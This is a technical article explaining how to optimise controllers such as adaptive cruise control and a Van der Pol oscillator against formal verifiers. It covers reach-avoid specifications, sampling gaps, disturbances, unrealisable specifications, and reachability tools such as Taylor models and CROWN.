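# Optimising a Controller Against a Formal Verifier: Environment Model, Rollout Specification and Certified Correctness

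## The problem and its parts

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as the software that sets a car's throttle or a drone's rotor speeds. Engineers usually design or train a controller first and test it afterwards. To optimise a controller against a formal verifier, the engineer instead starts by writing a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and a logical statement of what every run must achieve. A search then adjusts the numbers inside the controller until a program, the verifier, can prove that statement for all runs of the model at once. The method borrows from control theory, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits.

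### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, has all the parts of the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, worked with a very small model of it. The front car drives at a constant speed of 40. Two numbers describe the situation at any moment: the gap s between the cars and the speed v of the car behind. Together they are the state. The car behind can only accelerate or brake, by an amount u, and that is the action. The model is a pair of equations,

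ṡ = 40 − v  and  v̇ = −0.2v + u,

in which a dot means "rate of change". The gap shrinks while the car behind is the faster one, and drag slows that car in proportion to its speed.

A controller π is a function from the state to an action. For example, the 2021 experiments produced the controller u = 0.868s − 3.035v. Its two coefficients are its parameters, written θ; a neural network controller has many more. The controller reads the state once every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the control period, and holds the action constant until the next reading. Plugging the controller into the model M gives the closed loop, M[π], in which each reading determines an action that then affects the next reading.

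If the closed loop starts with a gap of 123 and a speed of 50, the formula gives an action of about −45, which is hard braking. After one period the gap is 122.3 and the speed is 44.6. After two periods they are 122.0 and 40.8, and after three they are 122.1 and 38.2. By then the car behind is slower than its leader and the gap has begun to widen. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions like this one, from one starting state over a fixed number of periods.

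The engineer decides what counts as a good rollout. Wang and colleagues required that, from any start with a gap between 122 and 124 and a speed between 48 and 52, the gap stay above 120 and the car reach a gap between 145 and 155 with its speed within half a unit of 40. A formula of this kind, which is true or false of each rollout, is called a rollout specification, ψ. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, call this "reach-avoid" pattern the most widely used specification that can be checked run by run.

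### Good averages and clean tests

Reinforcement learning pursues a different target. The designer gives each step a reward R, and the training algorithm looks for parameters that make the expected total as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ Σ βᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are here the whole state and the action at step t, β is a discount that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over rollouts. For the car, the reward was −100 in the danger zone and otherwise at most 20, falling off with distance from the goal. A training run lasted 200 steps, so a perfect one could earn 4,000. Now take a controller that spends five steps in the danger zone in one run out of 500. Those five steps cost it at most 600 points in that run, and about 1.2 points on average. Nobody would notice this in a training curve. A larger penalty makes the dip deeper, but an average over runs still implies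 nothing about any single run.

Tests of published controllers support this. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 reinforcement learning controllers for simulated walking machines, taken from a public collection. They checked each for the safety property that its own reward function encourages, which is staying out of "unhealthy" states. According to their table, 19 of the 25 failed. The check was a demanding series of random trials, which is still a weaker standard than a proof.

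Random trials can support a claim about how often a controller fails. If 1% or more of all starting states led to failure, the chance that 500 independent random starts would all go well would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So 500 clean runs justify more than 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of starts fail. No finite number of clean runs can prove that none fail, because there are infinitely many starting states and the bad ones may occupy a tiny region. In Wang and colleagues' second test system, an oscillator, a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the system safe in all 500 trial runs, but its safety remained unproven.

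Tests can also miss violations that occur between control instants, because training and testing usually sample the state only at those instants, as Wang and Zhu (2023) point out in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*. When the car starts from its worst permitted state, a gap of 122 and a speed of 52, two successive readings put the gap at 120.74 and 120.73, but it dips to 120.70 between them. This is harmless when the limit is 120, but if the limit were 120.71, every reading would pass even though the car had broken the rule.

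### Sets instead of samples

A verifier works with sets of states. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can be in, at a given time or during a given interval, from any permitted start. If that set never touches the danger zone, no rollout does. For a linear car with a linear controller, one can compute the reachable set exactly at the control instants. Nonlinear dynamics and neural networks generally rule this out, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, which is a set with a simpler shape that contains the whole reachable set and perhaps some states that never occur. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic step for a current tool, which takes a box of possible states and returns a box that certainly contains all their successors. Repeating this step produces a symbolic rollout, a chain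 of sets that covers every rollout.

The extra states make the method trustworthy, because if the larger set stays clear of the danger zone, the true set inside it does too. A verifier is sound if it reports "proved" only when the claim is true of the model. A complete verifier would also prove every true claim, but the extra states can prevent this, since the larger set may enter the danger zone when the true one does not. Better engineering can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. As Curcio and colleagues note, no algorithm can always determine even whether a satisfactory controller exists for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty.

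Li and colleagues' tool therefore has three possible results: "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". The search counts only "verified" as success and treats the other two as "not proved", even though they can describe very different controllers. In the cruise control experiment, the controller trained by reinforcement learning stayed safe in 99.8% of 500 runs, so roughly one run had already shown it to be faulty. The verifier nevertheless returned "unknown", because the sets it computed became too large after about ten steps. It would have returned the same result for a safe controller with equally loose bounds.

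### The problem in one line

With these parts, the problem is short to state:

find θ such that Verify(M[πθ], ψ) = true.

The permitted starting states do not appear separately because ψ contains them. Often the engineer also wants comfort, speed or low fuel use, and then the reward returns as an objective, with the proof as a condition:

maximise J(θ) subject to Verify(M[πθ], ψ) = true.

No amount of reward can compensate for a constraint violation in this problem. Curcio and colleagues state a stricter version that replaces the average reward with a guarantee for every scenario, in which the goal is to find the largest γ such that every possible scenario earns at least γ and none violates a constraint. They then relax this to a statistical version that they can solve.

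Because the verifier is incomplete, the condition also excludes correct controllers that this verifier cannot prove correct. An optimum is therefore the best controller among those the verifier can prove correct, and a more precise verifier may lead to a different optimum for the same car and specification.

In practice, it is hard to search directly for coefficients that make the verdict "true". If the computed sets for the car dip to a gap of 118 for one pair of coefficients and 119.5 for another, both pairs get the verdict "not proved". Changing either pair slightly leaves the verdict the same, so verdicts alone give a search no basis for choosing between the pairs or deciding which direction to move. The verdict is a step function of θ, with slope zero almost everywhere, so the search can only guess until it lands on a provable controller.

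The numbers behind the verdict are far more useful than the verdict alone. Li and colleagues' verifier decides yes or no by computing a bound on some quantity and comparing it with zero, so the bound can serve as a graded answer. A correctness loss is a graded answer in the form of a non-negative number. It measures how far the symbolic rollout is from satisfying ψ, and zero means proved. Measured by the shortfall in the gap alone, the two pairs above score 2 and 0.5, which gives the search a direction. Signal temporal logic, a specification language for real-valued signals, offers a precedent. Yin and colleagues describe a way to interpret its formulas that returns a degree of satisfaction instead of true or false.

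### Where the formulation comes from

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct, from a logical formula, a circuit that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the work that followed. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game in which the environment chooses inputs, the system chooses outputs, and a winning strategy for the system is a correct circuit. Their solution worked in principle but was too slow to be practical. From the 1980s, temporal logic, which expresses requirements such as "always" and "eventually", made the running time more manageable, and later tools synthesised real hardware components, including an arbiter for an industrial on-chip bus. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that roboticists then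 adapted these techniques to robot controllers, and that more recent work has applied formal specifications to learned controllers.

A car, however, has a continuum of states, whereas a circuit has finitely many. Church had not explicitly limited his question to finite machines; *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) recounts that researchers narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber. Yin and colleagues divide methods for continuous systems into those that first replace the system with a finite abstraction and those that work on the continuous dynamics directly. Optimising against a verifier belongs to the second group, with the added restriction that the engineer fixes the form of the controller in advance, such as two coefficients or a network of a given size, and leaves only θ open. This turns a search over all possible strategies into a search over a list of numbers, but the search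 can fail where a controller of another form would have worked.

Yin and colleagues separate verification, which checks a given closed loop, from synthesis, which produces the controller. Control engineers have traditionally designed a controller, then verified it, and started again if the proof failed. Wang and colleagues objected in 2021 that this can take many rounds and still end without a guarantee, particularly for neural networks, where retuning has unpredictable effects on the property being verified. They proposed "design-while-verify", which runs the verifier inside the tuning loop and uses the distances between its computed sets and the goal and danger zones to guide each change of the parameters.

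In the cruise control test, the new method needed about 60 parameter updates to reach a verified controller, while the reinforcement learning baseline made more than 13,000 and never reached one. I would not rely on that ratio, because each update in the new method calls the verifier, and in the oscillator test a single step took between 86 and 115 seconds. The baseline in the cruise control test was also given a small neural network because it had failed to learn a linear controller, and a network is harder to verify than a linear controller's two coefficients. The test does support the narrower claim that verifier feedback can lead a search to a provable controller, at least for systems this small.

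The formal statement, Problem 1, differs from the one-line version only in asking for both parameters θ and a region of starting states, inside the original one, for which the reach-avoid property holds. This allows partial success. For example, the full guarantee for one of the oscillator controllers held on only 60% of the intended starting region.

Wang and Zhu put the starting states back into the specification and named the task a "verification-based controller optimization problem", which consists of a model, a rollout specification, and a verifier that must return true. Their system, VEL, applies this to controllers written as short programs. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), which studies controllers that solve a small optimisation problem at every step, still calls for "co-design of control and verification", with simpler cost functions and fewer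 optimisation steps to keep the verifier's errors small.

### From model to certificate

For the car, the engineer first fixes the equations of motion and writes the starting region, the danger zone and the goal as inequalities. The verifier then computes a symbolic rollout for a trial pair of coefficients. The correctness loss measures how far the sets in this rollout intrude into the danger zone or miss the goal. The search changes the coefficients to reduce the loss, and the verifier runs again on the new closed loop. A loss of zero certifies that, from every permitted start and up to the chosen time limit, the modelled car keeps its distance and reaches the goal. The certificate applies to a real car only as far as the equations describe one. If the units are metres and seconds, the first braking command in the rollout above slows the car at more than five times the acceleration of gravity,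 which the two equations allow but no road car can do.

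## The environment model and the rollout specification

The car's equations allow impossible braking because nobody wrote a limit into them. A proof covers exactly what the model and the specification contain, so both need exact definitions. Wang and Zhu define an environment model as a structure

M = (S, A, F, R),

with an open slot for the controller. S is the set of states, each a list of real numbers, and A is the set of actions, also lists of real numbers. The transition function F takes a state and an action and returns the state one control period later. R is the reward for taking an action in a state.

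A differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), defines F, where x is the state and u is the action, so F doesn't need an explicit formula. The next state is the solution of this equation after one control period of length δ, starting from s_i, the state at reading i, with u fixed at π(s_i). Holding the action constant over each period is known as a zero-order hold.

Wang and Zhu require f to be continuous in u and Lipschitz in x. Lipschitz means that, for some constant L, moving the state by a distance d changes f by at most Ld. Without such a condition, the equation can have several solutions from the same starting state. For example, ẋ = √x is too steep at zero to be Lipschitz, and from x = 0 the state may stay at 0 forever or follow x = t²/4, so F has no single value. The Lipschitz condition also ensures that the distance between two runs under the same action grows by a factor of at most e^(Lδ)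 in one period, which helps when a verifier has to cover infinitely many starting states.

The environment model has a reward R, which the proof does not use. Wang and Zhu include it because they use reinforcement learning to train a first controller before they apply the verifier.

### What the specification means

A specification starts from predicates, which are conditions on a single state. In Wang and Zhu's language, a predicate combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The language has no "not", but the engineer can get the same effect by reversing inequalities. The engineer must replace a curved region with a polygon, drawn outside the curve for an obstacle and inside it for a target. Predicates cannot include actions or time, so a fuel budget or a moving obstacle needs an extra state variable, such as fuel used or time elapsed.

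Three predicates make a rollout specification:

ψ = φI reach φ1 ensuring φ2.

For a rollout s_0, s_1, …, s_T that starts in φI, the formula is true when

φ1(s_T) holds, and φ2(s_i) holds for every i from 0 to T.

The formula is true of a rollout if the last state lies in the target and every state on the way is safe. A controller π is correct for M and ψ if the formula is true of every rollout of M[π] that starts in φI. Either condition can be trivial. In Wang and Zhu's cart-pole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, every state is in the target, so only safety matters. In another of their benchmarks, every state is safe and the controller only has to reach the target.

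### The oscillator

Van der Pol's oscillator is a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, a position x₁ and its velocity x₂:

ẋ₁ = x₂  and  ẋ₂ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u.

Wang and Zhu fix the rest of the problem as follows.

- Start (φI): x₁ between −0.51 and −0.49, and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51.
- Obstacle: x₁ between −0.3 and −0.25, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.35.
- Target (φ1): x₁ and x₂ both between −0.05 and 0.05.
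- Timing: δ = 0.05 s and T = 120, so a rollout lasts 6 seconds.

The safety predicate φ2 describes everything outside the obstacle: x₁ ≤ −0.3 or x₁ ≥ −0.25 or x₂ ≤ 0.2 or x₂ ≥ 0.35.

Without control (u = 0), the system never reaches the target. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², then changes at the rate 2(1 − x₁²)x₂². This is never negative while x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the state cannot move closer to the origin there.

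The controller u = −3x₂ brakes in proportion to the velocity. From (−0.5, 0.5), the state moves towards the origin and is well inside the target after 6 seconds, so φ1(s_120) holds. But its nearly straight path crosses the obstacle, and about four successive readings fall inside it a little over half a second into the run. One such reading makes ψ false, so this controller is incorrect even though it reaches the target. A correct controller has to go around the obstacle. Wang and Zhu's uses two linear rules, one that avoids the obstacle and one that takes over for the approach to the target.

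### Arriving, passing through and staying

A rollout that enters the target after 3 seconds but drifts out and is still outside at 6 seconds fails ψ, because φ1 applies to the last state. It would pass if it were back inside at 6 seconds.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues used a different rule, which requires the state to enter the goal at some time up to T and remain safe through T, so the drifting rollout passes. They used the same boxes for the oscillator, but with a control period of 0.1 s and only 15 steps, so the state has 1.5 seconds to reach the goal. Two groups can therefore both report a "verified reach-avoid controller for the oscillator" after proving different properties.

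Other definitions relax the safety requirement after the system reaches its target. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) requires the state to be safe only until then. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) treats the goal region as absorbing, meaning that a run is assumed safe once it enters. This assumption suits a docking spacecraft, which has latched on by then, but not a car that has to keep driving.

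| Rollout | Wang and Zhu | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the target, drifts out, is never unsafe | fails | passes | passes |
| Enters the target, leaves, and is in the obstacle at a later reading | fails | fails | passes |
| Crosses the obstacle between two readings, then ends in the target | passes | fails | fails |

Whether the specification sets a deadline also matters. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) defines reachability as arrival after some finite number of steps, with no upper limit. A 120-step rollout cannot refute such a claim, because the state might still arrive at step 121.

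Wang and Zhu's rule is too strict for pass-through tasks, such as a drone photographing a site, where it rejects good controllers. Its practical advantage is that arrival has to be proved at only one known moment. Under the 2021 rule, rollouts may arrive at different times, and the proof has to cover all of them.

### States missed between samples

The last row of the table is possible because ψ, as defined, covers only the states at control instants, so it misses dips between them, like the one in the car's gap. A state moving at speed 2 can be at 0 at one instant and at 0.1 at the next, 0.05 s later. It then passes through any obstacle between 0.03 and 0.08, yet every φ2(s_i) can still hold.

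In the oscillator, sampling the state once per period would detect a sideways crossing of the obstacle, because x₁ changes by at most 0.35 per second inside it and crossing the full width takes almost three periods. A vertical crossing is easier to miss. From (−0.290, 0.360), just above the obstacle, an action of −4 brings the state to about (−0.276, 0.187), just below it, one period later. Both sampled states are safe, although the state passed through the obstacle between them.

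Coarser sampling can make a system look safer. In *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) studied a cart with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, each limited to between −10 and 10. For two sampling intervals, they computed the set of states from which some controller can respect these limits for ever. The set for an interval of 1.5 contained the whole set for 0.5 and additional states, even though a controller with the shorter interval can react more often.

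The extra states are not safe. A cart that starts at p = 6 and v = 10 and brakes at full strength is at 11, outside the limit, after 1 time unit. After 1.5 time units it is back inside at 9.75 and moving towards the middle. The coarse model misses the violation because it has no state at 1 time unit. When Schutz and colleagues instead required the limits to hold at every fine time step while the controller held its action for longer, the anomaly disappeared, and they proved that longer holds can then only shrink the safe set.

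*Sampled-data optimal control of linear fractional-order systems* (2026) reports a similar failure for systems whose motion depends on their past. An optimiser enforced the constraints only at the sampling instants, and the resulting trajectory violated them about 0.059 time units after the start.

One repair is to add a safety margin. In the speed-2 example, every point of the path lies within 0.05 of some reading, so an engineer who enlarges the obstacle by 0.05 on each side can safely check only the readings. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) turns this idea into a general condition. A function h measures how safe the state is, and the controller may let h fall from one reading to the next by at most a certain limit minus a fixed margin. If the margin is large enough for the sampling interval, the system is safe at all times.

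Wang and Zhu leave the definition of ψ unchanged and put the stricter requirement in the verifier, which bounds every state the system passes through during each period. Their certificates therefore prove more than ψ requires, but the verifier can also reject a controller that is correct by the definition. Such a rejection is right if the controller takes the system through the obstacle between readings.

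### Disturbances as an opponent

In the model so far, the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Yin and colleagues call such models deterministic. In a non-deterministic model, a state and an action lead to a set of possible next states, and in a stochastic model they lead to a probability distribution over next states. These differences change the kind of guarantee one can ask for.

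Engineers often make a continuous model non-deterministic by adding a disturbance d, which gives ẋ = f(x, u, d). The disturbance may vary over time but must stay in a known, bounded set D. For the car, the drag coefficient could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 instead of being exactly 0.2. A controller is then correct if ψ holds for every initial state in φI and every permitted disturbance, regardless of its probability.

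Requiring the controller to reach its target for every allowed disturbance d turns the problem into a game against an opponent who chooses d. For example, suppose ẋ = u + d, with u between −1 and 1 and a target at distance 3. If d stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the controller can apply full control toward the target and approach it at 0.5 per second or faster, so it arrives within 6 seconds whatever the opponent does. If d can range from −1 to 1, the opponent can cancel any u by choosing d = −u, so no controller is guaranteed to arrive.

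A correct controller is a single rule, fixed before the disturbance is chosen, that works for every disturbance. Finding a separate controller for each disturbance would be much easier, because each one could exploit full knowledge of the coming gusts. Chen and colleagues let the opponent, which chooses the disturbance, react to current and earlier control inputs but not to future ones. The controller can react only to the state, so the opponent has a small advantage, which makes the analysis conservative.

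They also give a formula for deciding which starting states the controller can win from. Choose a function hT that is non-negative exactly in the target and a function hG that is non-negative exactly in the safe region. The score of one run is

max over arrival times s of min( hT at time s, the lowest hG up to time s ).

The score is non-negative exactly when the run reaches the target and is safe until then. The controller maximises the score and the opponent minimises it. If V(x) is the value of this game from state x, the task is feasible from x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. Chen and colleagues obtain V by solving a partial differential equation. V covers controllers of every form, not only the form whose θ the engineer is tuning.

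A disturbance can also represent errors in the model. Because prediction errors accumulate between measurements, Schutz and colleagues let the bound on d grow until the next measurement arrives, then reset it. The proof cannot establish whether the bound is wide enough for a particular machine, so this has to be checked empirically.

### Jumps and richer formulas

Hybrid models describe systems that no single equation of the form ẋ = f(x, u) can, such as a ball that bounces or a car that changes gear. A hybrid model has several modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules that determine when the system switches modes and how the state changes when it does. These models are harder to verify. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that no algorithm can decide exact reachability for sufficiently general hybrid systems.

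Wang and Zhu's 14 benchmarks include one system that they identify as hybrid, a mountain car, which has too little power to drive straight out of a valley and must rock back and forth to build up speed. Verifying its final controller took 233 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the next slowest benchmark. They note that their tool is not yet optimised for hybrid systems, so I think the gap reflects this implementation more than hybrid models in general.

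Controllers can also introduce jumps, since a program with an "if" statement may change its action abruptly when the state crosses a boundary. Wang and Zhu avoid this by blending the two branches smoothly near the boundary. Kresse and colleagues keep the jumps. They divide the state space into cells with one fixed action each and split every computed set along the cell boundaries, so that each piece has a single known action.

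The specification can grow as well. In linear temporal logic (LTL), where F means "eventually" and G "always", Yin and colleagues write the reach-avoid task as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad. Signal temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, which makes the differences between definitions easy to see. For the oscillator, Wang and Zhu's verifier in effect checks

φI ⇒ ( G[5.95, 6] φ1 ∧ G[0, 6] φ2 ),

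because it bounds the state throughout the last period. The version from 2021 is

φI ⇒ ( F[0, 1.5] φ1 ∧ G[0, 1.5] φ2 ).

Many tasks do not fit the form "reach φ1 ensuring φ2". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and go to the break room at least once. Chen and colleagues consider a simpler extension, a list of targets to visit in a fixed order, each with its own safe region. The system could arrive at one target in a state from which it cannot reach the next. To prevent this, they work backwards, computing the states from which the last target can be reached and requiring the system to arrive at the previous target in one of them.

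Some requirements cannot be checked on a single rollout. Yin and colleagues mention the requirement that a robot always have an escape route to a safe region, even if it never takes it. Whether this holds depends on what the robot could have done, so a record of what it did is not enough to check it. Wang and Zhu leave richer logics to future work, and their results apply only to the reach-ensuring form.

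### Specifications that no controller can meet

A more realistic version of the car from the first section has limited actions, with u between −20 and 20. From the worst permitted start, the gap is 122 and the car is closing in at 12. Brakes and drag together can reduce its speed at a rate of at most 30.4, so it loses at least 12² / (2 × 30.4) ≈ 2.4 of the gap before it matches its leader's speed, and the gap falls below 120 whatever the controller does. Kresse and colleagues call the states from which a violation is unavoidable the losing set, and here the starting region overlaps it.

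Computer scientists call such a specification unrealisable. A search over θ does not reveal the problem, since "not proved" can also result from an imprecise verifier, an unlucky search or too simple a controller. A short calculation like the one above, or a computation of V where the system is small enough, can prevent a lot of fruitless optimisation.

One remedy is to assume more about the environment. The engineer replaces ψ with α ⇒ ψ, where α restricts what the environment may do. In a model with disturbances, this can simply mean using a smaller set D. Researchers have studied the choice of α most closely for finite systems such as circuits. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a hardware design example with three signals. The system must eventually grant every request, but must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel".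 If the environment sends "cancel" for ever, no system can comply.

Assuming that cancel never occurs makes the specification realisable, but it also lets the synthesised circuit ignore the cancel signal. The milder assumption that cancel is low at some point once a request arrives is not sufficient, because that point may come in the same step as the request, when the circuit may not yet be able to use it. Requiring the low point to come at least one step later is sufficient, though other assumptions would also work. Chatterjee and colleagues show that some specifications have no unique weakest assumption.

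*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) proposes an algorithm that first forbids as few environment moves as possible, then requires the environment to make certain other moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) argues that the number of forbidden moves is a poor measure, because forbidding one move can exclude far more behaviour than forbidding another. It instead compares assumptions by the runs they permit, and gives a counterexample to the earlier claim that a certain kind of minimal assumption is unique. It also notes that α ⇒ ψ is always achievable if the assumption α is the specification ψ itself, but this solution is degenerate because the implication then holds whatever the controller does.

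The opponent's winning strategy can suggest which assumptions are missing. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) computes that strategy, generates candidate assumptions that would exclude it, adds one, and repeats. This is a sensible way to debug a specification, provided an engineer judges whether each assumption is true of the actual surroundings. An algorithm can show that the task becomes possible if the car in front never brakes, but it can't determine whether that car will brake. A wrong assumption is serious because the system guarantees nothing on runs where the assumption fails, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) adds that a specification may remain unrealisable even with a restricted environment, and proposes satisfying it for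 as many inputs as possible instead.

The other remedy is to shrink the starting set. This too strengthens an assumption, since φI is the premise of ψ. If the car starts at a speed of at most 50 instead of 52, the gap shrinks by less than 1.8 under full braking, and a controller can meet the safety requirement from every remaining start. Something else must then ensure that the car is never faster than 50 when the controller takes over.

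Wang and colleagues automate the shrinking of the starting box after training the controller. Their procedure cuts the box into pieces, runs the verifier on each, keeps the pieces that are certified and cuts the rest more finely. This procedure produced the oscillator controller's guarantee, which covers only 60% of the starting box, the part with x₁ above −0.502. They also trained a second controller with a different measure of distance, and the verifier certified it on the whole box, so the discarded strip was not part of the losing set.

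## The verifier: bounding every rollout at once

A verifier carries a whole starting box, or one piece of a divided box, through the closed loop one control period at a time.

### One control period at a time

Wang and Zhu built their verifier on Flow*, a program that encloses the solutions of differential equations. The verifier checks a specification "φI reach φ1 ensuring φ2" in five steps.

1. Enclose the permitted starting states φI in a set Ŝ₀, in a shape that the program can compute with.
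2. Compute a set Â₀ that contains the controller's action for every state in Ŝ₀.
3. Solve the differential equation for all these states and actions together. This gives S₁, which contains every state that the system passes through during the first period, and Ŝ₁, which contains every state it can be in when the period ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from Ŝ₁, then from Ŝ₂, and so on up to period T.
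5. Check that the last set, S_T, lies entirely inside the target φ1, and that every state in every set satisfies the safety condition φ2.

The symbolic rollout is the sequence S₀, S₁, …, S_T, where S₀ = Ŝ₀. For the oscillator it consists of 121 sets, one for the start and one for each of the 120 periods.

The procedure is sound by induction over the control periods. Any rollout of the model from a permitted start has its first state in Ŝ₀. If its state at some reading lies in the set for that reading, then its action lies in the action set, so its path during the next period lies in the next S and its state at the next reading lies in the next Ŝ. The symbolic rollout therefore contains every rollout, and if its sets pass the checks in step 5, every rollout satisfies ψ. For this argument to hold, each computed set must be large enough, rounding errors included, but it need not be tight.

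Each S covers a whole period, so a successful proof also rules out violations between readings. The proof also requires the state to be inside the target throughout the last period. A rollout that enters the target 0.02 s before the end of a 0.05 s period satisfies ψ but makes this check fail.

A verifier can avoid the extra strictness by testing Ŝ_T, the set for the final instant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from an annual competition for programs that verify neural network controllers. In simulations, a model car reached its target only at the last moment of a 10-second run. The verifier JuliaReach proved the property by testing its set at exactly 10 seconds, which gave a tighter result than the last interval would have.

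### A correct controller that fails the proof

In its crudest form, step 3 combines every state in Ŝ₀ with every action in Â₀, including actions that the controller would never choose in that state. A system with a single state variable shows the damage. Let the state one period later be

x⁺ = x − kx,

where kx is the amount that the controller subtracts. The state starts between 0.8 and 1, the gain k is 0.5, and after two steps the state must lie between −0.4 and 0.4. This controller halves the state at every step. The true set is [0.4, 0.5] after one step and [0.2, 0.25] after two, well inside the target.

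Interval arithmetic computes only with the lower and upper ends of each quantity. The action 0.5x lies in [0.4, 0.5], and subtracting this interval from [0.8, 1] gives

[0.8 − 0.5, 1 − 0.4] = [0.3, 0.6].

The second step gives

[0.3 − 0.3, 0.6 − 0.15] = [0, 0.45].

The upper end is above 0.4, so the proof fails. The value 0.3 after the first step comes from subtracting 0.5 from 0.8, but the controller subtracts 0.5 only when the state is 1. Interval arithmetic does not track how the action depends on the state.

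The true set shrinks by half at each step, while the computed interval grows by half. After n steps, the interval's upper end is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1 × 1.5ⁿ, which is never below 0.45, so a longer run would not make the proof succeed.

Verification does succeed if the starting interval is cut in two. The same arithmetic takes [0.8, 0.9] to [0.1, 0.325] and [0.9, 1] to [0.125, 0.35]. Both results lie inside the target, and the two halves together cover every start. The controller was therefore correct, and the verdict depended on how the verifier represented its sets.

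### Taylor models

A better description expresses each state in terms of the starting state. If the starting state is x = 0.9 + 0.1z, with z anywhere between −1 and 1, then the action is 0.45 + 0.05z. Subtracting the action leaves 0.45 + 0.05z, because the shared variable z lets the terms partly cancel. The second step gives 0.225 + 0.025z, whose range is exactly [0.2, 0.25].

Nonlinear systems produce terms that a short polynomial cannot capture, and a Taylor model bounds these with an error interval. For example, squaring 0.9 + 0.1z gives 0.81 + 0.18z + 0.01z². A linear Taylor model keeps 0.81 + 0.18z and adds the interval [0, 0.01], which contains every possible value of 0.01z².

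Differential equations need one more idea, since their solutions rarely have a formula. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the standard method, Picard iteration, in which the verifier guesses an enclosure and then tests the guess. Take ẋ = −x over a period of 0.1, starting from some x₀ in [0.8, 1]. A reasonable guess for the state at time τ is

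x₀(1 − τ) + an error in [−0.001, 0.006].

The verifier inserts this guess into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates. The result is x₀(1 − τ) again, now with an error in [−0.0006, 0.0051]. The new interval lies inside the guessed one, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies in the enclosure. If the new interval had extended beyond the guessed one, the verifier would have widened the guess and tried again.

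The drawback of Taylor models is their size. A polynomial of order 3 has up to 20 terms for an oscillator with two state variables and time. For a drone with 12 state variables and time, it has up to 560 terms per variable, and at order 5 up to 8,568. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and, in a slightly richer version, the products of time with each variable. This loses some precision but lets the calculation fit the fixed-size arrays that graphics processors handle well. With this representation they enclosed 100 time steps of six coupled drones, a system with 72 state variables, in about 0.2 seconds. Along the position axes, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. The real excess is smaller, because simulated runs underestimate the true spread.

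### Linear bounds for neural networks

Taylor models work better for smooth equations than for neural networks. Shen and Chou report that linear Taylor models become too loose as they pass through a network's layers, and that higher-order ones require too much computation for large networks. CROWN, which was designed for neural networks, bounds each output between two linear functions of the input.

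It starts from the individual neurons. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues give its bounds when x lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The verifier can use any α between 0 and 1. If x cannot change sign, the neuron is linear and the bounds are exact. Similar pairs of bounds exist for sines, products and most other operations in controllers and equations of motion.

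Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1.5]. CROWN replaces the ReLU with its upper line, 0.5x + 0.5, and the x terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ 0.5. The lower line, αx, gives y ≥ 0 when α = 0.5, so the bounds are [0, 0.5], which is the exact range. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −0.5, so the choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds.

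In a deep network, CROWN makes these substitutions layer by layer, working backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the network's input. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Each pass first requires bounds on every neuron's input, and the verifier gets the tightest of these by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. Every neuron whose input may change sign loosens the result, so large networks and large sets produce loose bounds.

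A verifier for a closed loop must pass these bounds back to the differential equation. Shen and Chou write that earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN typically converted sets to plain intervals at the handover, which discards the relation between state and action, as in the scalar example. They instead give the upper and lower lines the same slope. In the small network above, this turns the ReLU into 0.5x plus an error in [0, 0.5], which is already a linear Taylor model. Shen and Chou count the competition tool CROWN-Reach among these earlier combinations, but its developers say in Sasaki and colleagues' report that it combines the two representations symbolically.

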